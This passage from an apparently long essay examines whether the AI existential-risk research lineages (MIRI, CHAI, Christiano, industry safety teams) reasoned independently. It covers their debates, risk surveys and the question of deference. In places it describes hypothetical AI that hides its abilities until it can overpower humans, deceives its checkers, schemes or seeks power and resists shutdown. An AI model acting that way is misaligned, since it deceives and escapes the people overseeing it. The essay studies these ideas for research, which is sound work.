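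In a 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticises the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He calls it a vague argument with hidden assumptions, but still treats AI that escapes human control as a serious risk. This suggests that he too checked the reasoning, even if he first heard it from others.

### OpenAI's founders

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced both of the men who started the discussions that led to OpenAI. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman made his first public case for AI risk in a February 2015 blog post. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. Like Omohundro, he argued that such a machine could be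 dangerous without being malicious. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Amodei, an early adviser to the largest funder; Karnofsky, that funder's director; and Muehlhauser, MIRI's director.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed.

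The emails assume the danger is real and discuss who should control the technology. In 2017, for instance, the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). MIRI and Russell, by contrast, feared that a powerful AI would not obey anyone.

The founders did consider at least one objection from the rationalist community. In January 2016 they discussed *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which argued that publishing everything could help a careless group build a dangerous AI first. Sutskever conceded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to success. But Alexander shared the founders' belief in the danger and criticised only their response to it.

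Altman restated the argument in his own words and asked for comments on it, so he did more than take it on trust. Musk's emails and public remarks contain much less reasoning, and his concern can be traced to Hassabis and Bostrom. Neither man's belief adds much to the opinions of the people who persuaded him.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Neither worked for any of the four lineages while it was forming. In 2023 both announced that they had become worried about advanced AI.

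Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely. He had long assumed that making computer models more like the brain would improve them, but he now suspected that they already learned better than brains do. Thousands of copies of a neural network can each train on different data and then combine what they have learned by sharing changes to their internal connections, while people can share knowledge only through slow methods such as language. The largest models also seemed to store far more facts than any person does, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. He no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away.

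This reasoning came from Hinton's own research, with no obvious influence from MIRI. However, it shows only that machines might overtake people. To explain why that would be dangerous, he argued that a machine able to set its own intermediate goals would find that more control helps with almost everything. Omohundro and Bostrom had made the same argument years before, and Hinton had met Bostrom. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom reports that Hinton told him that governments would misuse AI, and that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

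Bengio had even more contact with the lineages. He spoke at FLI's Asilomar conference in 2017, and during the 2019 Facebook argument between Russell and LeCun, he asked LeCun to answer one of Russell's points. The same year, he endorsed *Human Compatible* on its cover as essential reading about machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend". Another Turing Award winner, Judea Pearl, wrote in his own cover endorsement that the book had made him a convert.

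Yet Bengio did not make the danger a priority until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In blog posts the following year, he wrote that he had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but the new systems had convinced him it could come much sooner. He argued that human-level intelligence must be possible in other machines because brains are biological machines. He also argued that a computer with human-level learning ability would surpass people, because computers can absorb more data and share what they learn faster. Such a system could be extremely dangerous, he reasoned, if its goals conflicted with human interests.

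Both men knew of the argument for years before they acted on it, and both changed their minds because of what AI systems could do. Goldman's "non-discriminating reflector" would have agreed at once, so their agreement counts as some evidence. It is strongest as evidence of how soon machines might surpass people, which they were unusually well placed to judge. It is weaker evidence on whether such machines would turn against human interests, because they had already heard that case from Bostrom or Russell. LeCun had access to the same arguments and systems and remained unconvinced.

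### The arguments and their roots

An arrow in this diagram means that the idea, or the person who held it, is known to have reached the next person. It does not prove that this persuaded them.

- **Machines could overtake people: several roots.**
  - Turing → Good → Vinge → Yudkowsky
  - Kurzweil's forecasts → Legg
  - Hinton's comparison of computers and brains
- **People will give machines the wrong objective: several roots.**
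  - Folk tales → Wiener → CHAI
  - Russell and Ng's work on rewards → CHAI
  - Yudkowsky's 1998 reply to Bostrom → MIRI
  - Amodei and Clark's boat race → OpenAI
- **Intelligence does not guarantee good motives: one main root.**
  - Hume's distinction → Bostrom → Yudkowsky → MIRI
- **Almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek resources and resist interference: a few roots, which soon joined.**
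  - Minsky's remark → Russell and Norvig's textbook
  - Yudkowsky's reassessment of his own design in 2002 → MIRI
  - Omohundro → Bostrom → Russell and Altman
- **Taken together, these could lead to an existential catastrophe: one main root, in the long exchange between Bostrom and Yudkowsky.**
  - Yudkowsky's essays → Christiano
  - MIRI's online debates → Legg → Hassabis → Musk
  - *Superintelligence* → Musk and Altman → OpenAI
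  - Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writings → Russell → Bengio

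## How similar were their assumptions and their estimates of catastrophe?

The lineages inherited an argument from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others that depends on four assumptions: that human-level AI is feasible within decades, that capable AI systems will pursue goals, that most goals give a system reasons to gain power, and that a failure could be irreversible. By 2021 leading figures in all four lineages accepted some version of each assumption. They still disagreed about how fast AI would improve, whether people would see warning signs, whether anyone could align systems built by machine learning, and how likely a catastrophe was.

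### What did all four take for granted?

| Assumption | MIRI | Christiano | CHAI | Industry safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within decades | substantial chance before 2100 | possibly soon | about 80 years (Russell) | even odds by 2028 (Legg) |
| Capable systems pursue goals | yes | probably, depending on their training | yes | yes, in most early research |
| Most goals favour gaining power | yes | yes, but Yudkowsky's argument is too loose | yes | in founders' writing, seldom in technical papers |
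| Failure could be irreversible | yes | yes | yes | in founders' writing, seldom in technical papers |

The dates in the first row differ by more than half a century. They come from Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 paper for MIRI, Russell's *Human Compatible*, and answers that Legg gave on LessWrong in 2011. Many people outside the network also expect human-level AI this century, so shared funders and forums can't be the only reason for this belief. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to predict events, runs a large panel of AI experts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the panel's median date for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming it arrives before 2100.

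MIRI and CHAI built the second assumption into their mathematical models. The agent in MIRI's shutdown problem and the robot in CHAI's game each have an objective by definition, so neither model can show whether real systems would have one. Christiano's version was more cautious. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that rewarding a system doesn't reliably make it want the reward. But he thought a sufficiently capable system with almost any motive might behave well during training, because good behaviour would preserve its influence.

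Some people inside the network rejected the assumption. Karnofsky proposed tools that had no goals of their own. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at FHI, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that companies could provide superhuman abilities through many separate services, each with a limited task, without building a general agent.

Researchers with links to CHAI, including Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, proved a formal version of the third assumption. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in many environments most possible goals favour keeping options open. Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign each outcome a value at random, the machine must stay on to reach the best one three times out of four. However, the theorem assumes ideal agents with randomly chosen goals,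 and engineers don't build ideal agents or choose goals at random.

Company researchers relied least on the fourth assumption. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, the cleaning robot's owner could fix the damage from most of its accidents. So most of the evidence that the companies shared the whole argument comes from founders such as Legg and Altman.

In November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that "in the old days" he had to argue that superintelligence was possible, that intelligence did not guarantee good motives, and that very different goals would lead to similar behaviour. By then, he said, most people close to Open Philanthropy had other objections. His remark is good evidence that the funder's circle had accepted these premises, but we can't tell from it whether the sceptics had changed their minds or stopped taking part.

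### The 2021 conversations

After interviewing Christiano in 2019, AI Impacts wrote that many of his disagreements with MIRI were "messy" and that nobody had yet made them precise. MIRI tried to clarify such disagreements in private text chats, which began on 5 September 2021 with Nate Soares as moderator. MIRI lists Yudkowsky, Christiano, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Shah (by then at DeepMind), Carl Shulman of FHI and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy among the participants. Karnofsky and Tallinn joined later, so funders of the field were debating people they had funded. None of those named was then a member of CHAI.

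Ngo opened by agreeing with Yudkowsky that people would find it very hard to align an arbitrarily capable AI. He was more hopeful because he expected AI systems to do most of the work on alignment before anyone faced the hardest version of the problem. Yudkowsky replied that he thought the first few groups able to build artificial general intelligence would have between three months and two years before too many others could build it and one of them destroyed the world. The first groups would have to use their AI to prevent this.

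His example of something drastic enough was tiny self-replicating machines that would melt every graphics processor, the kind of chip developers use to train AI. He did not intend anyone to do it. But he thought it would be safer for an AI to design such machines than to solve alignment, which would require it to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

They then disagreed about whether a machine could be very intelligent without pursuing goals in the world. Ngo imagined training an AI only to prove mathematical theorems. He expected that it could become far better at this than any person and still have no goals outside mathematics. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning without acting much like an agent.

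Yudkowsky answered that abilities are harder to separate than they look. A system that drives red cars superbly will also have some ability to drive blue ones, because both tasks depend on the same skills. He thought that proving hard theorems and manipulating people also had more in common than Ngo realised. He described GPT-3 as a huge collection of memorised, shallow patterns. He conceded that a similar system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach, but he didn't think that would help anyone solve alignment.

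When Ngo asked what the deeper skills had in common, Yudkowsky said that he had not had much luck explaining this to anyone, according to MIRI's published transcript. That makes his argument hard to check, because anyone who accepted it would have to rely partly on his judgement, which Ngo did not do. When they resumed, Ngo objected that Yudkowsky's early writing on self-improving AI had relied too heavily on a powerful abstraction. In a written case later that month, Ngo pointed out that AI had already met several "grand challenges" while remaining far from general intelligence.

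### How fast would AI improve, and would anyone be warned?

In a 2018 essay, Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. At recent growth rates, output takes more than 20 years to double, so even his "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history. In a fast takeoff, AI would have much less effect on the economy until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

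According to MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay on 14 September 2021 and then argued with Christiano about it. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) traces the dispute back to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson compared AI progress to the slow development of machinery from gears to steam engines to railways. Christiano also expected continuous progress, but much faster. In his 2022 list, he agreed with Yudkowsky that the world would probably go from feeling AI's first large effects to being unrecognisable within years, possibly months.

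They differed more about warning signs. Yudkowsky often imagined an AI that hid its abilities until it could overpower humans. Christiano replied that developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, and that this training would weed out any system that held back. He therefore expected people to see AI do almost equally impressive things before it could design molecular machines. He also thought researchers could study deception in advance. But he accepted that there might be no clear warning before AI became dangerous, and that AI systems could seize power abruptly.

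Both men thought AI companies should take far more care, but the speed of takeoff still matters for planning, because researchers can learn from early failures only if those failures are survivable. Christiano accepted that developers would have to succeed on the first attempt once a failure would be fatal, but he thought they could learn something before then.

In the conversations, Christiano and Yudkowsky also estimated the chance that, by 2025, an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano said less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16 per cent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one on this kind of question. This small shift concerns the pace of AI progress rather than its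 danger.

### Could anyone align machine-learning systems?

Christiano listed 19 agreements with Yudkowsky and more than 20 disagreements. He agreed that AI has a good chance of irreversibly taking power from humanity, and that no existing alignment plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision. He also agreed that people probably can't write any reward that would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent machine to maximise as hard as it could.

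He argued that nobody yet knew how hard alignment was, because society had spent very little effort on it, whereas Yudkowsky had concluded that it was close to hopeless. He considered MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility weak evidence of the problem's difficulty, because MIRI would also have failed at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

The two men also drew different lessons from biology. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people use contraception. Yudkowsky feared that training would shape an AI's goals just as unreliably. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because developers, like breeders, can choose which behaviour to encourage. He thought people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the range of behaviour we see today, and that the method might fail only at abilities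 far beyond ours.

Christiano expected AI to help with alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought people could use its ideas safely because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Some readers doubted this, pointing to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map), which mathematicians accepted for 11 years before someone found a flaw. A machine trying to deceive its checkers could hide a flaw on purpose.

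Christiano called many of Yudkowsky's arguments sloppy or overconfident, so the list is further evidence that he did not simply defer to Yudkowsky. The list can't show whether CHAI or the companies would have reached the same 19 conclusions.

### How likely did insiders think a catastrophe was?

In a comment under his list, Christiano put the risk of humanity losing control of its future to AI at about 20 per cent. Yudkowsky thought it close to certain. When Legg was asked in 2011 for the probability of human extinction within a year of human-level AI, he said it might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

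In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a short survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term questions about AI. He sent it directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, FHI and Open Philanthropy passed it on to their colleagues. Forty-four people replied, or about 38 per cent.

He asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, for either of two reasons. The first was that humanity did not do enough technical safety research, and the median answer was 20 per cent. The second was that AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The answers to the second question varied greatly by employer:

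| Employer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (five people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named employers except MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| No employer given | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone | 40% | 30% |

No respondent named DeepMind as an employer, and 17 of the 44 named no employer at all, so the survey can't support a full comparison of the four lineages. The MIRI figure is also fragile, because only five of the 17 people there who received the survey answered it. If the other 12 would all have answered 30 per cent, MIRI's true mean would be about 45 per cent. The five answers also aren't independent, because they came from colleagues who discuss the subject every day. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the five answers would be worth about one and a half independent ones.

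Bensinger also did not say whether "drastically" meant losing a tenth of the future's value or nearly all of it. A future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of the best possible one. One respondent answered 50 per cent to the second question but said that a narrower reading would lower the answer to about 15 per cent.

A 2020 survey, which an FHI research scholar helped to run, shows how much such choices can matter. Its 75 respondents came from more organisations than Bensinger's, and only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, a third of the median in Bensinger's survey, even though the question covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including deliberate misuse, which should have made the answers higher. They had to choose from a list with 14 options below 10 per cent and only two above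 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger's respondents knew that he worked at MIRI, which could have pushed their answers up.

The evidence still shows real disagreement. Wording alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between MIRI and OpenAI, because respondents from both answered the same question. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would answer the first question with more than 10 per cent. Only 11 of the 19 such researchers who responded did.

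### What did people outside the network think?

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. In 2022, nearly half gave at least 10 per cent and a quarter gave zero. About 17 per cent of those invited to the 2022 survey took part. The 2023 survey was the largest, with 2,778 respondents.

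Most of these authors had no connection to the lineages, but the surveys were not entirely separate from the network. AI Impacts began as a project at MIRI, and researchers who already worried about AI may have been more willing to answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that brought together specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats with "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually accurately. Participants read one another's reasons and could win money for persuading others. The organisers hoped they would converge on good estimates, but *The Extinction Tournament* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2023) reports that they mostly didn't. The specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger.

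Many of the tournament's experts also had ties to effective altruism. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, according to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the format would affect experts less, but could not say by how much.

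The institute later recruited 22 people because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. After readers complained, the institute corrected the panel's first report, which had presented predictions of other panellists' opinions as ordinary probabilities (comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe the error). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. The median expert gave 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if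 it is rapid. These conditional estimates are for mass death, not specifically for extinction, which would be much worse, or for AI taking permanent control, which could happen without that many deaths.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's 44 respondents | 2021 | AI's failure to follow its deployers' intentions makes the future drastically worse | 30% |
| Machine-learning authors | 2022 | AI's long-run effect is extremely bad | 5% |
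| Tournament experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) to 10% (rapid) |

The estimates in this table can't be ranked because they cover such different outcomes. Still, insiders' estimates are several times higher than those of the other groups, and broader wording probably explains only part of the gap.

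### The 2026 survey of safety leaders

The 59 leaders in the table answered a survey in February 2026 before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risk. Their estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and half fell between 14 and 50 per cent.

One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had recommended essays to them by central members of that group. The organisers then polled these guests, he said, and reported that the field's leaders agreed. He guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the guest list was selective but thought the essays had less influence than the critic supposed, since many guests had probably answered the poll before reading them. Another critic named five groups that he thought were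 outside the organisers' circle, including MIRI, academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee estimated that about half of these groups were decently represented among the guests.

The objection is strong against using the 25 per cent median as an expert estimate of the danger, because a meeting about existential risk has little reason to invite people who think the risk is negligible. It is weaker against the survey's other findings. The same respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk that AI seizes power for itself, the problem the alignment lineages had studied most, and clearly towards spending more on the risk that people use AI to seize power.

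### Can people disagree widely and still share a bias?

Even if insiders' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 5 to 95 per cent, a common source could have raised everyone's starting point while leaving them free to disagree about the rest.

Suppose three researchers would have put the risk of catastrophe at 1, 5 and 30 per cent if they had never encountered the network. They all absorb the same mistaken assumption, which multiplies the odds each gives to catastrophe by five. Their estimates become about 5, 21 and 68 per cent. They now seem to disagree more than before, although all three estimates are too high.

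To see why this happens, write each person's estimate as the logarithm of the odds:

Lᵢ = t + b + eᵢ.

Here t is what an unbiased reading of the evidence would give, b is the error everyone shares, and eᵢ is person i's own error. The difference between two people is then

Lᵢ − Lⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ.

The shared error b has disappeared, so disagreement inside a group cannot show how large b is. In Bensinger's survey, 91 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent to the second question, and nobody in the 2026 survey gave less than 5 per cent, whereas a quarter of the machine-learning authors answered zero. A shared upward bias would produce this pattern, but so would selecting worried people, or a real danger that most outsiders had not examined.

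Outsiders can share a bias too, so comparing them with insiders doesn't settle the matter. People who predict short-term events well often do so by assuming that the world will continue much as before, which would lead them to underestimate something unprecedented. The tournament's superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad around 2035, and its experts expected it around 2030. Both dates were too late. The superforecasters' larger error is a reason to give their low estimates of AI risk less weight, though someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

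### Did they all expect the wrong kind of AI?

We can test whether the lineages were independent by looking for shared mistakes, because groups that reason independently should usually make different ones. Scholars who compare old manuscripts use the same test. Two scribes may both write the correct word because each copied carefully, but if both make the same odd mistake, one probably copied the other or both used the same faulty copy.

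The best candidate for a shared mistake is the kind of AI the early schools expected. Much of their work was about an agent that learns to maximise reward by acting in the world. Examples include MIRI's ideal agents, CHAI's robots, DeepMind's warehouse robot and the Atari players that Christiano and his colleagues trained. Yet the first widely used systems with broad abilities were language models, which developers initially train to predict text. In 2021 Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind observed in *Alignment of Language Agents* that safety researchers had paid more attention to machines that act on people's behalf than to systems that only use language.

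That September, Yudkowsky still suspected that simply making language models larger would not produce true general intelligence, because GPT-3 had not learned deep enough ways of solving problems. Ngo was more hopeful, saying he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training as agents in complex environments before they could reason.

Christiano and OpenAI are the main exceptions. Amplification was always about answering questions, and in 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in ordinary language while a person judged them. A year later they and their colleagues used human feedback to train GPT-2, an early language model. Amodei also helped to lead the work on GPT-3, and Anthropic studied language models from the start. Christiano wrote in 2022 that five years of progress in language modelling had made it more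 likely that imitating human thought would be a competitive way to build powerful AI, and he put the chance at something like 50 per cent. So one lineage and a large part of another had turned to language models years before ChatGPT.

The mistake was also common outside the network. In the mid-2010s, DeepMind's success with Atari games and Go made reinforcement learning look like the most promising route to general intelligence, even to AI researchers with no interest in catastrophe. Each school could have made the mistake by following the news in its field, so the shared mistake is little evidence that one school got it from another.

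The expectation of reward-trained agents was partly right. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to make language models solve long problems and act as agents. But these models had first learned a great deal about human language and values from text, and few early researchers had planned for that order.

Other mistakes were not shared. Christiano criticised Yudkowsky for expecting that a small group, rather than a large industry, would probably build the first real AI. Prosaic alignment had not assumed this. Yudkowsky overestimated how complex a general system's design would have to be, while Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each subject. The schools' errors were therefore partly independent, especially about how AI would develop. But MIRI and CHAI drew their clearest arguments about power and shutdown from the same model of an agent maximising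 an objective. If that model describes real AI systems badly, both sets of arguments will be wrong for the same reason, even if neither group copied the other.

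## Did the shared network produce the agreement?

The four lineages shared donors, forums, colleagues and several assumptions about advanced AI, but that doesn't prove the network caused the agreement. Some observers think money, forums and the desire for status spread the belief in catastrophic risk to people who would not otherwise have held it. Others think people who already believed in the danger found one another, and funders chose to support them. Researchers in the field often say they examined the argument themselves and found it convincing.

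These explanations lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | Did belief come before funding? | Do funded groups dissent? | Do people with nothing to gain accept the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network spread the belief | Usually not | Seldom, especially from the funder's main beliefs | Seldom |
| Believers found one another | Yes | Yes, except on the belief they were chosen for | Seldom, and those who do tend to join |
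| People judged the argument | Sometimes | Yes, wherever the argument looks weak | Some do, if the argument is good |

Money explains the founders' beliefs poorly. Selection and deference explain more about the people who joined later, though nobody has measured how much.

### Forums, training and money

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, studied how the belief spreads. Their 2024 paper, "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", treats the field as a community with its own values and its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, then analysed four mechanisms that develop and pass on the community's beliefs:

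1. web forums and career advice
2. forecasts about AI
3. research papers on AI safety
4. prize competitions

They begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of her subject. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI and humanity's future. The group's discussions about doing the most good persuade her to work on risks from AI. She takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in her spare time she reads safety papers that other members post on the forums. She can then influence how the company, and perhaps the government, thinks about AI.

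The example shows how someone could absorb a belief without meeting anyone who disputed it. But Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe one community in detail and did not examine parallel ones in depth, so we can't tell from their work whether the community's members would have believed something different without the forums and prizes. Climate scientists also have student societies, forecasts and prizes, but these are no reason to doubt that the climate is warming.

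Ahmed described how the project began in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was giving large sums to the field. Ahmed expected the money to make an already close-knit community more influential, so she and her colleagues started the project. Some of the money went to computer science professors, who used it to take a term off teaching for research. According to Ahmed, they thought of it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere" and did not look into the ideas behind it. If so, they could accept the money without sharing the donor's beliefs.

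FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund closed. Ahmed had asked her colleagues why their study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023, but by 2024 she thought it was bigger than ever. That counts against the idea that the belief depended on FTX's money, though not decisively, because Open Philanthropy was still making grants and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month FTX failed.

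Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers, and that they had also considered earlier reviews from elsewhere. Some of the earlier reviewers had complained that the papers sounded negative about the community or generalised about people. The critics, who were a close-knit group like the field they criticised, therefore relied partly on each other to check their work. Their description may still be accurate, but people inclined to disagree have scrutinised it less.

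### Can a small community mistake groupthink for truth?

Celia Ford makes a similar case about the field's social life in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. She argues that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, groupthink can be mistaken for truth and a few ideas can dominate. One of her examples is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. It began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and has hired people from AI companies, from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists.

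Her best example of a fashion is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a neural network reaches its answers by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, money and status influenced what people studied. But researchers can follow a fashion in methods without changing their minds about whether AI could be catastrophic.

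Ford also cites a group of researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with studies from about 50 years ago that claimed to have taught apes language. They worried that people who already feared dangerous AI would read too much into its behaviour, much as the ape researchers had with their animals' signs. A small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers on scheming. This is a more serious problem for anyone counting opinions, because a shared belief could lead several teams to misread their experiments in the same way.

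Some readers who replied to Transformer thought the criticism was out of date. One wrote that safety programmes had once recruited mainly from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where most of the interested people were before ChatGPT, but now deliberately recruited elsewhere. Another said that most participants in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, published at a major conference. These are reasonable objections to Ford's account of the field in 2025, but the first reader conceded that recruitment had been narrow earlier, when the four lineages were forming.

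Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as Ford discloses. The publication nevertheless criticised the influence of such funders, which is some evidence that Coefficient Giving's grantees can dissent.

### How much did people defer?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, thought something had gone wrong in how effective altruists formed their views about AI. Answering questions on the movement's forum in 2020, he recalled a strong feeling among people concerned with the long-term future that AI risk was by far the most urgent problem, that powerful AI would probably come soon and that it would arrive suddenly. Some had wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long to be useful. He thought average opinion had become noticeably less gloomy over the previous three years.

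Garfinkel doubted that new evidence could explain the whole change. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared more than a decade earlier, and some had. Machine learning had already largely replaced older approaches to AI when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. So people had misjudged the arguments, either by being too confident before or by becoming too relaxed since. Garfinkel was unsure why, but he believed that there had been "too much epistemic deference", that people had done too little to criticise the classic arguments soon after the book came out, and that many had underestimated how uncertain or optimistic prominent researchers were.

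The last of these is a particularly awkward kind of deference, because followers who overestimate how certain their leaders are can end up more confident than the leaders themselves.

Very few people were working on AI risk in 2017, so Garfinkel thought the money and careers that effective altruists put into it might have been justified even if the reasoning was poor. But in 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he said he would want the arguments to be much better analysed before he urged people in other good careers to switch to AI.

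In 2022, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raised the same concern about timelines, meaning estimates of when very capable AI will arrive. The post suggested that people were treating one another's estimates as independent when all of them might come from about ten people. One reader replied that in 2018 he had asked more than a dozen people why they expected AI to reach a certain level soon, and they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from others and traced it to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The prediction came true about a year later. Hassabis may have had excellent reasons for it, but the reader had heard one person's opinion repeated by more than a dozen people.

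Another reader described deferring to Yudkowsky about the danger itself. After reading his essays in 2014 and 2015, this reader felt that the argument made sense but was "mostly deferring", having noticed how much smarter Yudkowsky was on such subjects. A third reader warned that people can defer without realising it. Someone who hears technical reasons for a forecast may think they convinced her when she was really trusting the speaker, who may also have left out opposing reasons.

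### Whom did forum users say they deferred to?

The post on timelines also invited readers to take a survey, and 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong did so in October 2022. They ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Giving first choices more weight changed the order only slightly.

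Apart from themselves, respondents relied most on five people. Cotra and Karnofsky worked for the largest funder, Christiano and Yudkowsky had founded two of the lineages, and Kokotajlo was at OpenAI. The organisers thought Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano based their views on similar assumptions or arguments, so they also counted those three as one group, which reduces the five people to three sources. One reader of the survey had expected respondents to defer more than they did to AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers.

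The survey is weak evidence about how the lineages formed. Anyone could answer, so the respondents may not be typical even of forum users, and they answered years after most of the founders had formed their views. The survey also covered only timelines, and someone can adopt Cotra's timeline while judging independently whether AI would be dangerous.

It is also hard to know what "myself" meant, because the survey did not define how much checking a person had to do before an opinion counted as her own. One reader suggested that people chose this answer partly because it is "cool" to have independent views. The organisers also did not ask how much weight respondents gave to each person they named. If some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to Cotra or Yudkowsky, there were fewer independent sources than the survey suggests.

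### Did believers find one another?

Bostrom's early hiring at FHI fits the selection explanation. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he wanted very intelligent people who were willing to work on subjects without an established method. One of his first recruits was Anders Sandberg, who was already interested in the future of humanity. But Sandberg and Bostrom had both been members of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, so their agreement probably had a common source.

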